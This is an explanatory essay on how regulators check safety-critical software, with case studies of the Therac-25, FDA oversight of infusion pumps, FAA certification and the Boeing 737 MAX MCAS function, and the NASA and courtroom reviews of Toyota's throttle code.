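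At a group meeting in March 1987, hospital physicists asked AECL for the source code, and the company refused. Its quality manager said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he couldn't name them. AECL later paid a consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no faulty path through any of them, but would not vouch for the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, because it was complex and time was short. AECL fitted interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. Leveson and Turner credit users, rather than AECL or the regulators, with finding the problems and forcing the company to respond.

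### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or patient programs. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of injuries and other problems involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). The FDA put 14 of the recalls in its most serious class. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm. Some manufacturers blamed nurses for entering the wrong numbers, but the FDA concluded that many of the problems came from the pumps' design.

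*Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) describes several infusion pump failures. Some pumps counted one key press as two, so 20 millilitres became 200. A buffer overflow, the type of error that let viruses into Diebold's voting computers, shut down one pump, and the patient later suffered brain death. Another patient died because a clinician set the interval between doses to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, on a screen where the hours and minutes fields were ambiguously labelled.

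The FDA had mostly dealt with such failures one at a time. In April 2010 it announced its first action covering a whole class of devices, with stricter application requirements, help for manufacturers and advice for users. At the time, it was also dealing with known safety problems in Baxter's Colleague pumps. MD+DI, a trade magazine, reports that the FDA rejected Baxter's correction plan because it would have left the pumps in use on patients until 2013.

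### Analysing the manufacturers' code

The FDA had traditionally checked how manufacturers developed software and how they tested the finished device. In its description of its software laboratory, the FDA concedes that examining the process gives only indirect insight into the program's quality, and that comprehensive software testing is possible only in the simplest systems. A modern pump can contain more than 100,000 lines of code.

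The laboratory used static analysis, including a commercial tool called CodeSonar. Suppose that a pump contains this instruction:

```
n = number of letters in the drug name
copy n letters into a space for 20
```

A tester who enters "morphine" sees nothing wrong. The tool instead treats the length of the name, n, as an unknown and follows the possible paths through the program, tracking what each path implies about n. If an earlier line rejects names longer than 20 characters, the tool gives no warning. If any path allows a larger n, the tool reports the line and the conditions that lead to it.

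When one widely used device failed, FDA investigators ran CodeSonar on its 200,000 lines of code. According to Medical Design Briefs, the tool found 82 of the 118 bugs the manufacturer knew about from complaints, about 70%, and another 45 that nobody had reported. If it also found about 70% of all the bugs, there were roughly 183, and some 20 of them had escaped both the complaints and the tool. The true number is probably higher, because the tool can't detect some kinds of mistake that also rarely lead to complaints. The article's author was an executive at GrammaTech, which sells CodeSonar, and he doesn't give the number of false alarms or say how many of the bugs could have hurt anyone.

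Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* describes an investigation, possibly the same one, in which the FDA found over 100 defects in 210 person-hours. California's voting-machine reviewers assumed a reading speed of 100 lines an hour, at which one person would need 2,000 hours to read 200,000 lines.

The FDA could see a device's code either after a failure or before a sale. BioSpace's *Using Static Analysis To Evaluate Software In Medical Devices* explains that after a failure, the manufacturer must normally investigate the cause itself and report to the agency. Medical Design Briefs does not say on what terms the FDA obtained the failed device's code, but the comparison with the manufacturer's own bug list suggests that the manufacturer cooperated. In its 2010 *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*, the FDA offered companies a voluntary analysis of their code before they applied to sell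 a new or modified pump. A company that accepted would get a free check, but it would also show its regulator its mistakes just before asking for permission to sell. Companies with the worst code perhaps had the most reason to fear the analysis, even though they would benefit most from it.

### A pump that nobody owns

The FDA also tried a method that didn't require access to proprietary code. With researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland, it developed the Generic Infusion Pump, a public set of safety requirements and models for a pump that delivers pain medication. Companies can adapt them to check their own products.

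A model of this kind describes the pump as a set of states, such as idle, infusing and alarm, with rules for moving between them. Software can then check every sequence of moves in the model against a requirement. Fu's example of a good requirement is that the pump stop if the dose exceeds the patient's prescription. A requirement that pressing "start" begins the infusion would be much less useful, because a pump could satisfy it and still deliver a fatal dose. After verifying the model, the designers still have to show that the real program matches it.

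This method could catch mistakes that static analysis misses. CodeSonar looks for errors such as buffer overflows and can't check whether a pump delivers the dose a doctor prescribed. But the FDA could only invite manufacturers to use the models. The FDA later wrote that it had succeeded in carrying out the initiative's planned actions, but this doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed.

### What a manufacturer submits today

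FDA guidance from June 2023, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, sets out what the agency expects to see before a device goes on sale:

- a description of the software, its requirements and its architecture
- an analysis of the hazards and how the manufacturer has reduced them
- an account of the development process, or a declaration that it followed a recognised standard
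- test methods and results
- a history of versions and a list of known bugs, with the reasons for leaving each one unfixed.

If a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone, as is normally the case with a radiation machine or an infusion pump, the manufacturer should also send detailed design specifications and the tests of individual parts of the program. Manufacturers do not normally send source code. Outside laboratories read the source code of Nevada slot machines, but usually not that of pumps that deliver morphine.

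Congress added cybersecurity requirements in December 2022 for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Fu had described hospital machines running outdated versions of Windows, and had cited testimony to Congress that a computer worm had infected at least 300 devices from one manufacturer. A 90-day notice rule delayed the repairs. Manufacturers must now submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, provide updates, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial and open-source components in the product. When researchers discover a flaw in a common component, the list shows which devices contain it, but it doesn't reveal errors in the manufacturer's own code.

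The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also sets out the agency's expectation that manufacturers will analyse their code, run simulated attacks and submit the results. The agency updated the guidance in June 2025 to cover the new law. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, refers to a further version dated 3 February 2026 and writes that this version treats a device's labelling as part of its security. Quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 let FDA inspectors see companies' internal audit reports, which the old rules had shielded. For devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance. These measures give the agency more of the manufacturer's own evidence but do not routinely give it the program.

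### Are documents enough?

Regulators have reasonable grounds for relying on documents. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought of, and that the coding errors in the Therac-25 were unusual. Someone who reads only the code could confirm that it does what its designers intended and miss that they intended the wrong thing. Leveson and Turner also warn that overly strict standards can shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government. The FDA has also had few people who could read code, as Fu found that it employed only a small number of software experts.

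The Therac-25 partly supports this view. A reviewer with today's package would have seen that the hazard analysis ignored programming errors, that software had replaced the interlocks and that AECL had no proper test plan. Those findings should have been enough to stop the machine or force AECL to restore the interlocks. Either step would have protected patients from both bugs, even if no one had found them. But the documents would probably not have revealed the bugs, because AECL didn't know about them.

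Infusion pumps kept failing after the FDA published guidance on software documentation in 2005. A manufacturer's list of known bugs can include only those it has found, and the static analysis tool CodeSonar found 45 that were missing from one manufacturer's list. Static analysis would not have caught the confusing labels for hours and minutes, but a trial with nurses might have.

The reliability of documents also depends on the company that writes them. Fu recommends that independent experts evaluate the software. After the Therac-25 accidents, the Canadian physicist J. A. Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. Under either proposal, outside reviewers would catch some of what a company overlooks or leaves out, without the FDA having to read every line of code. Nevada's use of testing laboratories shows that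 manufacturers can operate under such a rule, although the fees would be a greater burden for a small medical company than for a casino supplier.

Even sound software can be installed on the wrong device. Synaptic Digest, a newsletter, describes a recall of Baxter's Sigma Spectrum pumps, in the FDA's most serious class, after the company found version 8 software on some version 6 pumps and version 6 software on some version 8 pumps. The mismatch could cause a pump to deliver too much or too little of a drug, and reviewing either version's documents or code would not have revealed it.

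## Aircraft software: certification by process and delegation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Like the FDA, it approves software mostly on the manufacturer's own evidence, but it expects much more detail. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in December 2011 by RTCA, a private standards organisation, which sets out what a developer has to plan, write, test and record. FAA engineers examine samples of the records and the code, and company employees acting for the FAA do much of the remaining review. Airliners certified this way have an excellent safety record. However, a software function approved through this process in the Boeing 737 MAX played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, although it worked as Boeing had designed it.

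### Severity sets the level

Engineers can estimate how often a valve or a wire will fail, but software doesn't wear out, so its failures can't be estimated the same way. Testing can't show that a program meets the target for the most dangerous failures either, because that would take a billion hours (about 114,000 years). DO-178C therefore prescribes an amount of work instead of a failure rate. The manufacturer first carries out a system safety assessment to determine what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed or misbehaved. The worst outcome normally decides the software's level, which sets how much work is required.

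| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
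| Major: a much heavier workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount of code |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | Nothing |

If the manufacturer understates the severity of a failure in its safety assessment, its programmers work to a lower standard and the FAA has less reason to examine the software closely.

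### From requirement to code to test

The developer turns the requirements for a system into requirements for its software, then into a design, source code and a binary. Testers write tests from the requirements, and the records link each item to the ones before and after it. If a requirement has no code, the work is unfinished, and any code that no requirement calls for must be justified or removed.

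This would have made things difficult for Volkswagen, which would have had to document a purpose for its acoustic function. But a dishonest developer can write a requirement that sounds harmless.

The coverage rule for level A is called modified condition/decision coverage. Take spoilers, the panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to reduce lift, and suppose that they follow this invented rule:

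```
if armed and (left_wheels_down or right_wheels_down):
    raise_spoilers()
```

The three conditions can combine in eight ways. At level C, one test that raises the spoilers is enough, since it runs every statement. Level B needs a second test in which they stay down. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests can do this:

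| Test | Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Rise |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in the right wheels, and tests 1 and 4 only in the arming. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

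If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the faulty program would still pass two tests that together satisfy level B, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Test 1 would catch the mistake, because the spoilers would stay down when only the left wheels had touched the runway.

All four tests compare the program with its requirement. If the spoilers should also wait for a second sensor to confirm the landing, but the requirement omits this, the program will still pass every test.

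### Sampling the code

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describe sampling as the main way to check compliance. A reviewer might choose one requirement and follow it through the design, the source code and the binary to a test and its result. Reviewers can do this at their own desks, but at the developer's premises they can also question the programmers and see the test equipment. The source code is part of the design that the FAA approves, so the agency's engineers can examine it without taking it away. DO-178C requires the developer to submit only a plan, an index of the software's configuration and a final summary. Before official test flights, inspectors check that the approved version is on the aircraft.

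The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) divided software reviews into four stages: planning, development, testing and final approval. The 2017 version dropped part of the chapter on reviews to make them more flexible. Under the 2018 version, the number of reviews depends on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the developer's experience, and can be zero. Authorised company staff can carry out the reviews for the FAA.

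Optional worksheets help the FAA decide how closely to examine a project. A developer earns points for experience, cooperation and past success, up to 212, and a score above 130 brings the lightest scrutiny available for that software level. A completely novel design lowers the score by only ten points, so an established manufacturer could propose one and still score 202.

### Company staff who act for the FAA

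US law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private people. Boeing has an authorised unit of its own employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs comply with the rules. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. According to their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing airliner programme.

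Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the panel did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself. The regulator gains expertise it could not easily hire, and the US airlines that fly these aircraft had lost one passenger in over ten years. But delegation works only if the regulator understands the product well enough to supervise the people acting for it. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and later let it accept more. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the employees doing this work. Boeing expected them to try to resolve difficulties inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts, and to report back on any conversation with those experts.

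### MCAS grows after its safety assessment

To fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, which sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In a steep test turn at high speed, the pilot felt the control column's resistance slacken, which the rules do not allow. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), its purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

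| Version of the MCAS requirements | Content | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only, as on a military tanker that already used MCAS | Boeing analysed this version |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests, because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall | Boeing did not update the assessment |
| Revision E | The version that the FAA certified in March 2017 | Boeing did not update the assessment |

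Boeing reasoned that extending MCAS to low speeds required no new analysis because high speed was the critical case. But MCAS could also move the stabiliser further at low speed. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that a single activation could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees in the original design and by 2.5 degrees in the final one.

Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing considered manageable. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* names this assumption as one reason Boeing rated the failure as "major". A pilot who needed ten seconds would have faced the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing further assumed that the crew would correct the aircraft's trim after each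 activation, so that repeated activations would be no worse than one.

Boeing had to show that one "hazardous" MCAS failure had a probability of at most one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours could meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong here.

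Another analysis considered only the worst failure of the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated this failure as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis left out the case in which only one sensor was wrong, which was enough to trigger MCAS because it used one sensor at a time.

### What the FAA knew

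Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but Boeing spread the details over several documents and gave them to separate groups. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The certification plans did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then passed them to Boeing's unit.

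*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded the finding over several years, according to CBS News, but Boeing never reported it to the FAA.

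In 2013 Boeing tried to avoid having MCAS defined as a new function, which would have meant higher costs, more scrutiny and more training. Engineers, including one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, later raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA, and they did not.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's senior programme managers approved the redesigned MCAS. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA's training specialists and Boeing's chief project engineer did not fully understand the function. The engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

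### Why a line-by-line review could have passed MCAS

In simplified form, the program's logic was:

```
if flaps_up and autopilot_off and angle_of_attack > limit(speed):
    move stabiliser nose-down, by up to amount(speed)
if the pilot trims: wait five seconds, then allow another activation
```

A careful reviewer who compared each line with its requirement would have to report that the code was correct. The program reads the specified sensor, uses the specified limits, and becomes ready again after the specified wait. Its low-speed values match the approved table. The first decision has three conditions, and four tests cover it to the level A standard.

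The danger was that the requirements did not make MCAS compare the two sensors or stop after one activation. Boeing had written a broader requirement that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and the House committee concluded that the design violated it. But no particular line of code corresponds to that requirement, so checking it meant giving MCAS a false reading and watching how ordinary pilots coped while all the resulting alarms went off.

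A reviewer could have found the flaw by reading this program, or a one-page description of it, and asking what would happen if the sensor was wrong. But that question was part of the safety assessment, and a code reviewer would normally have accepted the assessment's answer.

### The crashes and the investigations

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a mechanic replaced one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, and the new one gave false readings. On the next flight, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the crew of flight 610 tried to counter it, before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines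 flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board.

Indonesia's final accident report listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the missing information in the manuals and the faulty replacement part. It also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The earlier Lion Air flight gives both sides some support, because its crew stopped MCAS but needed an extra pilot to work out how.

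The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it served the company it was supposed to regulate. In a summary (2020), the committee added that the oversight structure itself creates conflicts of interest.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more restrained. It concluded that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, and that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This is plausible, but the four-second assumption, for which the panel found no supporting studies, came from the FAA's own guidance. FAA engineers who followed that guidance might have accepted Boeing's analysis unless they had also seen the simulator result.

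### Two errors in certified software

The Boeing 787's generator software had an error that a code reviewer could have found. In May 2015 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, because a counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then shut down its generator as a precaution. If an airline had switched on all four main units together, all four generators would shut down at once and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight.

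The 248-day limit seems to come from a 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second. Such a counter can normally hold a value no larger than 2,147,483,647, which it reaches after about 248.6 days. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in the Therac-25's one-byte counter. Coverage tests can easily miss it because the line that adds one runs correctly in every short test. Having four units did not help because they all ran the same program. Boeing discovered the problem in laboratory testing and reported it before any aircraft was known to have lost power this way. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days until a software correction was ready.

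An error in the Airbus A320 came to light on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue aircraft flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus investigated and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the elevator and aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus warned operators of about 6,000 aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day. Most of the aircraft needed only a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware.

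Returning to the previous version was an acceptable remedy, which suggests that the update had made the computer less able to cope with corrupted data. Reading the new code alone might not have revealed this, since the program could be correct whenever its memory was intact. A reviewer would have had to compare the two versions or deliberately corrupt the data in a test. The regulators' own reviews did not find either error.

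### The 2020 reform

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about software they have added because the aircraft would otherwise fail the handling rules. MCAS fits both descriptions. The law also restricts delegation until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

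Some of the technical rules took longer. The FAA finished updating its safety-assessment rule in August 2024, although the update was based on recommendations from 2001 and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to hurry. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through decisions about pay.

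The FAA still routinely delegates certification work in 2026. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly, a task the FAA had taken back after the crashes and production problems. The law also requires manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks, but this requirement is not yet fully in force because the FAA's 2024 rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

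## Toyota's throttle software: two reviews, two conclusions

The FAA approves an airliner's software before the aircraft can carry passengers, but no US authority approves the software that opens a car's throttle. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate when it suspects a defect. After drivers had complained for years that their Toyotas sped up on their own, two outside groups reviewed the throttle software. NASA engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no software defect that could cause the acceleration by itself. In 2013 Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Toyota, told an Oklahoma jury that the same software had probably caused a fatal crash, and Toyota lost the case.

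### Why NHTSA called in NASA

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota used sensors, a motor and software instead of a mechanical link to connect the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration from 2000 to 2010, and 3,054 of them concerned Toyotas. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick. But more than half of the reports NASA reviewed described a large throttle opening with no known cause.

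Congress asked for a study of the electronics. NHTSA recruited NASA for its expertise in computer-controlled systems, electromagnetic interference and software, Quality Digest reported. Eight of the 33 specialists on NASA's team were software engineers or computer scientists.

Toyota gave the NASA team its source code, drawings and engineers' time, but controlled the rooms where the team worked. The study's software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes two offices in California, one in a Toyota building and the other at a law firm. The team used Toyota's computers, encrypted its own tools to protect them, and agreed not to take any code away. It met Toyota's engineers several times a day and submitted more than 100 formal requests, which staff in Japan worked overnight to answer.

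### What NASA concluded

The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and focused on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose program has more than 280,000 lines. The engineers used three static analysis tools. They also modelled six parts of the program and used software to check every sequence of events, as with the FDA's Generic Infusion Pump. Three of the models passed. Two showed problems that could occur only with unrealistic timing delays, and the sixth, on how the software learns the pedal's resting position, was inconclusive.

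NASA identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. The first required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In a pedal from one customer's car, the team found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, had caused one such fault. The second was a malfunction in the main processor that the backup chip did not detect. The team searched the code for anything that could cause this malfunction and found nothing.

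The engineers cautioned that failing to find proof that the electronics had caused the incidents "does not mean it could not occur". But Ray LaHood, the Transportation Secretary, announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota welcomed the findings as rigorous scientific analysis, according to Lexus Enthusiast (2011).

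NASA had stated several limits to its review that LaHood's summary left out. The team could not watch what happened inside the engine computer as it ran. It had no full simulation of the car to test the program against, and it had not analysed some sections of code it considered risky. It had not tested enough to know how the car would behave if the computer restarted unexpectedly.

Ordinary driving was also unlikely to reveal a rare fault. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, Toyota's 35 million miles of system testing had about a 1 in 40 chance of including such an event, although the true rate may be higher because drivers don't report every incident.

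Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

### The experts in Bookout's lawsuit

In 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in her 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota's recalls did not include her car, according to Claims Journal (2013).

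Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired Barr in 2011. He wrote in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012. They read the code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements, as experts in lawsuits usually do. Toyota called the software its "Crown Jewel", according to Benjaminson's *Text of @embeddedbarr Michael Barr's censored blog post after Bookout trial win* (2014). The team had the code for about 18 months and started from NASA's published findings.

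The jury found against Toyota in October 2013. The company settled within days, according to a thread on a Prius owners' forum (bwilson4web's *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*, 2013), so no appeal court reviewed the experts' evidence.

### How one failed task could leave the throttle open

Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he prepared for the trial, sets out the failure. The engine computer runs 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on the main processor. The court kept the name of one of them secret, so witnesses called it Task X. In simplified form, two of the tasks work like this:

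```
Task X:
    command = throttle angle for (pedal position, cruise control)
    if a sensor or the throttle has failed: limit the engine's power
motor control task:
    turn the throttle to command
```

Suppose a driver presses the pedal to join a motorway, and Task X sets the command to 50%.

1. A fault changes one bit in the operating system's record of which tasks to run, and Task X stops.
2. The driver lifts their foot, but nothing recalculates the command, so it stays at 50%.
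3. The motor control task still works. It keeps reading the old command and holds the throttle half open.
4. The software's five emergency modes, which should limit the engine's power, do nothing because they are also part of Task X.

Two protections remained outside Task X. One was a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it. NASA understood that the lowest-priority task reset the timer, so a serious fault would soon cause a restart. Barr found that a routine driven by the clock reset it, and could keep doing so after most tasks had stopped.

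The other protection was the monitor chip, a second processor that checked the first. With Task X stopped, the chip could not determine what the driver wanted, but it could still cut the engine if the driver then started braking. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, when the task failed, the chip did nothing until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people in a runaway car would think to do.

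Testers stopped Task X in real cars. In one test, with cruise control set to 68 mph, the car went above 90 mph, and the throttle stayed open for 30 seconds before the test ended.

### What could stop the task

The tests show what happens after Task X stops, but not what could stop it. Barr argued that a random hardware fault could flip the bit or a software error could overwrite it.

NASA's engineers had considered corrupted memory. They believed that the main processor's memory corrected single-bit errors automatically, and that the software kept a second copy of important values for comparison. Barr found no automatic correction in that memory and no second copy of the throttle command or of the operating system's record of tasks.

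The two reviews also disagreed about the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps track of unfinished jobs. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite neighbouring data, which in the Camry belonged to the operating system. Toyota calculated that the software would use at most 1,688 of the stack's 4,096 bytes, or 41%. NASA noted that Toyota's tool could not account for recursion, in which a function calls itself, and that the Camry's software contained some. Barr put the figure at 94% before counting recursion, because Toyota had missed about 350 functions and the operating system's own needs. That would leave about 250 bytes free.

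Barr did not show that the stack had overflowed in Bookout's car. He conceded that he could not identify the particular defect with certainty, and explained that restarting the engine erases the evidence. He based his opinion partly on the circumstances of the crash. There was no sign of a trapped floor mat, mechanical inspections had found nothing wrong, and Schwarz had said that Bookout was alert and using the brakes. According to Koopman (2014), who testified alongside Barr, the plaintiffs also argued that 150 feet of skid marks implied that the throttle was open while she braked.

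### Toyota's reply and the case for driver error

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, which Barr rejected outright, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). A Toyota witness, Mr. Ishii, testified that all car software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. Toyota's software expert pointed to the system's several layers of protection and described the brake check as a deliberate safety feature.

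Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, reported that Toyota also asked a federal judge to strike Barr's report, arguing that it introduced a new theory of the defect too late. In a case about another 2005 Camry, a federal judge admitted many of the experts' opinions in part but excluded testimony about a supposed "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013). Toyota had won both injury cases that reached a verdict between the recalls and Bookout's trial.

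Sceptics who blame drivers for most incidents have good evidence. Drivers have reported unintended acceleration in many makes of car, including cars with mechanical throttles. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, though the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed there was one. Complaints did rise after publicity. The brakes should have stopped most of these cars. In NHTSA's tests, a Camry travelling at up to 30 mph slowed adequately with the throttle partly open and no power assistance, though the driver had to press the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may sincerely report that the brakes failed.

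These arguments explain most of the complaints better than they explain every crash. If drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in 99% of the 3,054 Toyota cases, about 30 cases would still need another explanation. NASA accepted that drivers had caused some incidents but thought the available data could not show how many.

Safety engineers argued over this in a mailing-list discussion, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*. One wrote that Barr's tests had proved the faults possible, and asked how anyone could show they had not occurred in this accident. Another replied that Toyota's lawyer should have asked whether the car's crash recorder supported Barr's sequence of events and what would have kept the driver from stopping the car with the brakes. According to NASA's report, the 2005 Camry's recorder stores nothing from before a crash, so it would not have settled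 the dispute.

### What the two reviews did differently

| | NASA's team | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the electronics cause the incidents that drivers reported? | Was the software defective, and did it probably cause this crash? |
| Code | Mainly the 2005 four-cylinder Camry | The same car, plus other models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Monitor chip | Toyota did not supply its code | Read the code from Denso, the supplier |
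| Tests | Electrical faults and interference, on simulators and cars | Individual tasks stopped in running cars |
| Time with the code | About four months | About 18 months |
| Client | NHTSA | Lawyers suing Toyota |

Both teams studied the 2005 Camry closely, so the difference in models explains little of why their conclusions differed. Access to the monitor chip mattered more. Ishii admitted under oath in May 2012 that Toyota did not have a copy of that chip's source code, so the company could not have reviewed the last check on its own throttle. A lawsuit allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to question Toyota's staff under oath, which NASA could not do.

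The two teams also saw some of the same weaknesses and judged them differently. NASA counted 11,528 variables that any task could change, and said they made the program hard to check. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Koopman told the jury that five or ten such variables would be fine but more than 10,000 was unsafe. NASA was looking for a way that one of those variables could open the throttle, while Koopman only had to persuade the jury that a careful company would not have built the software this way.

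Barr's clients stood to gain if he found defects, and this shows in what he chose to count. He told the jury about more than 80,000 violations of an industry coding standard, but many of the violations NASA had found concerned programming style and had no clear connection to acceleration. His evidence on the stack and the failed task is stronger, because Toyota's experts could examine the same code and repeat the tests.

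### What "no defect found" can mean

NASA checked a small random sample of the ways tasks used shared variables and found nothing wrong. It estimated that a full check of 9,273 of these variables could take 17 to 34 weeks, at least as long as the whole software study. If five of the 9,273 had been unsafe, a random sample of 100 would have missed all five about 95% of the time.

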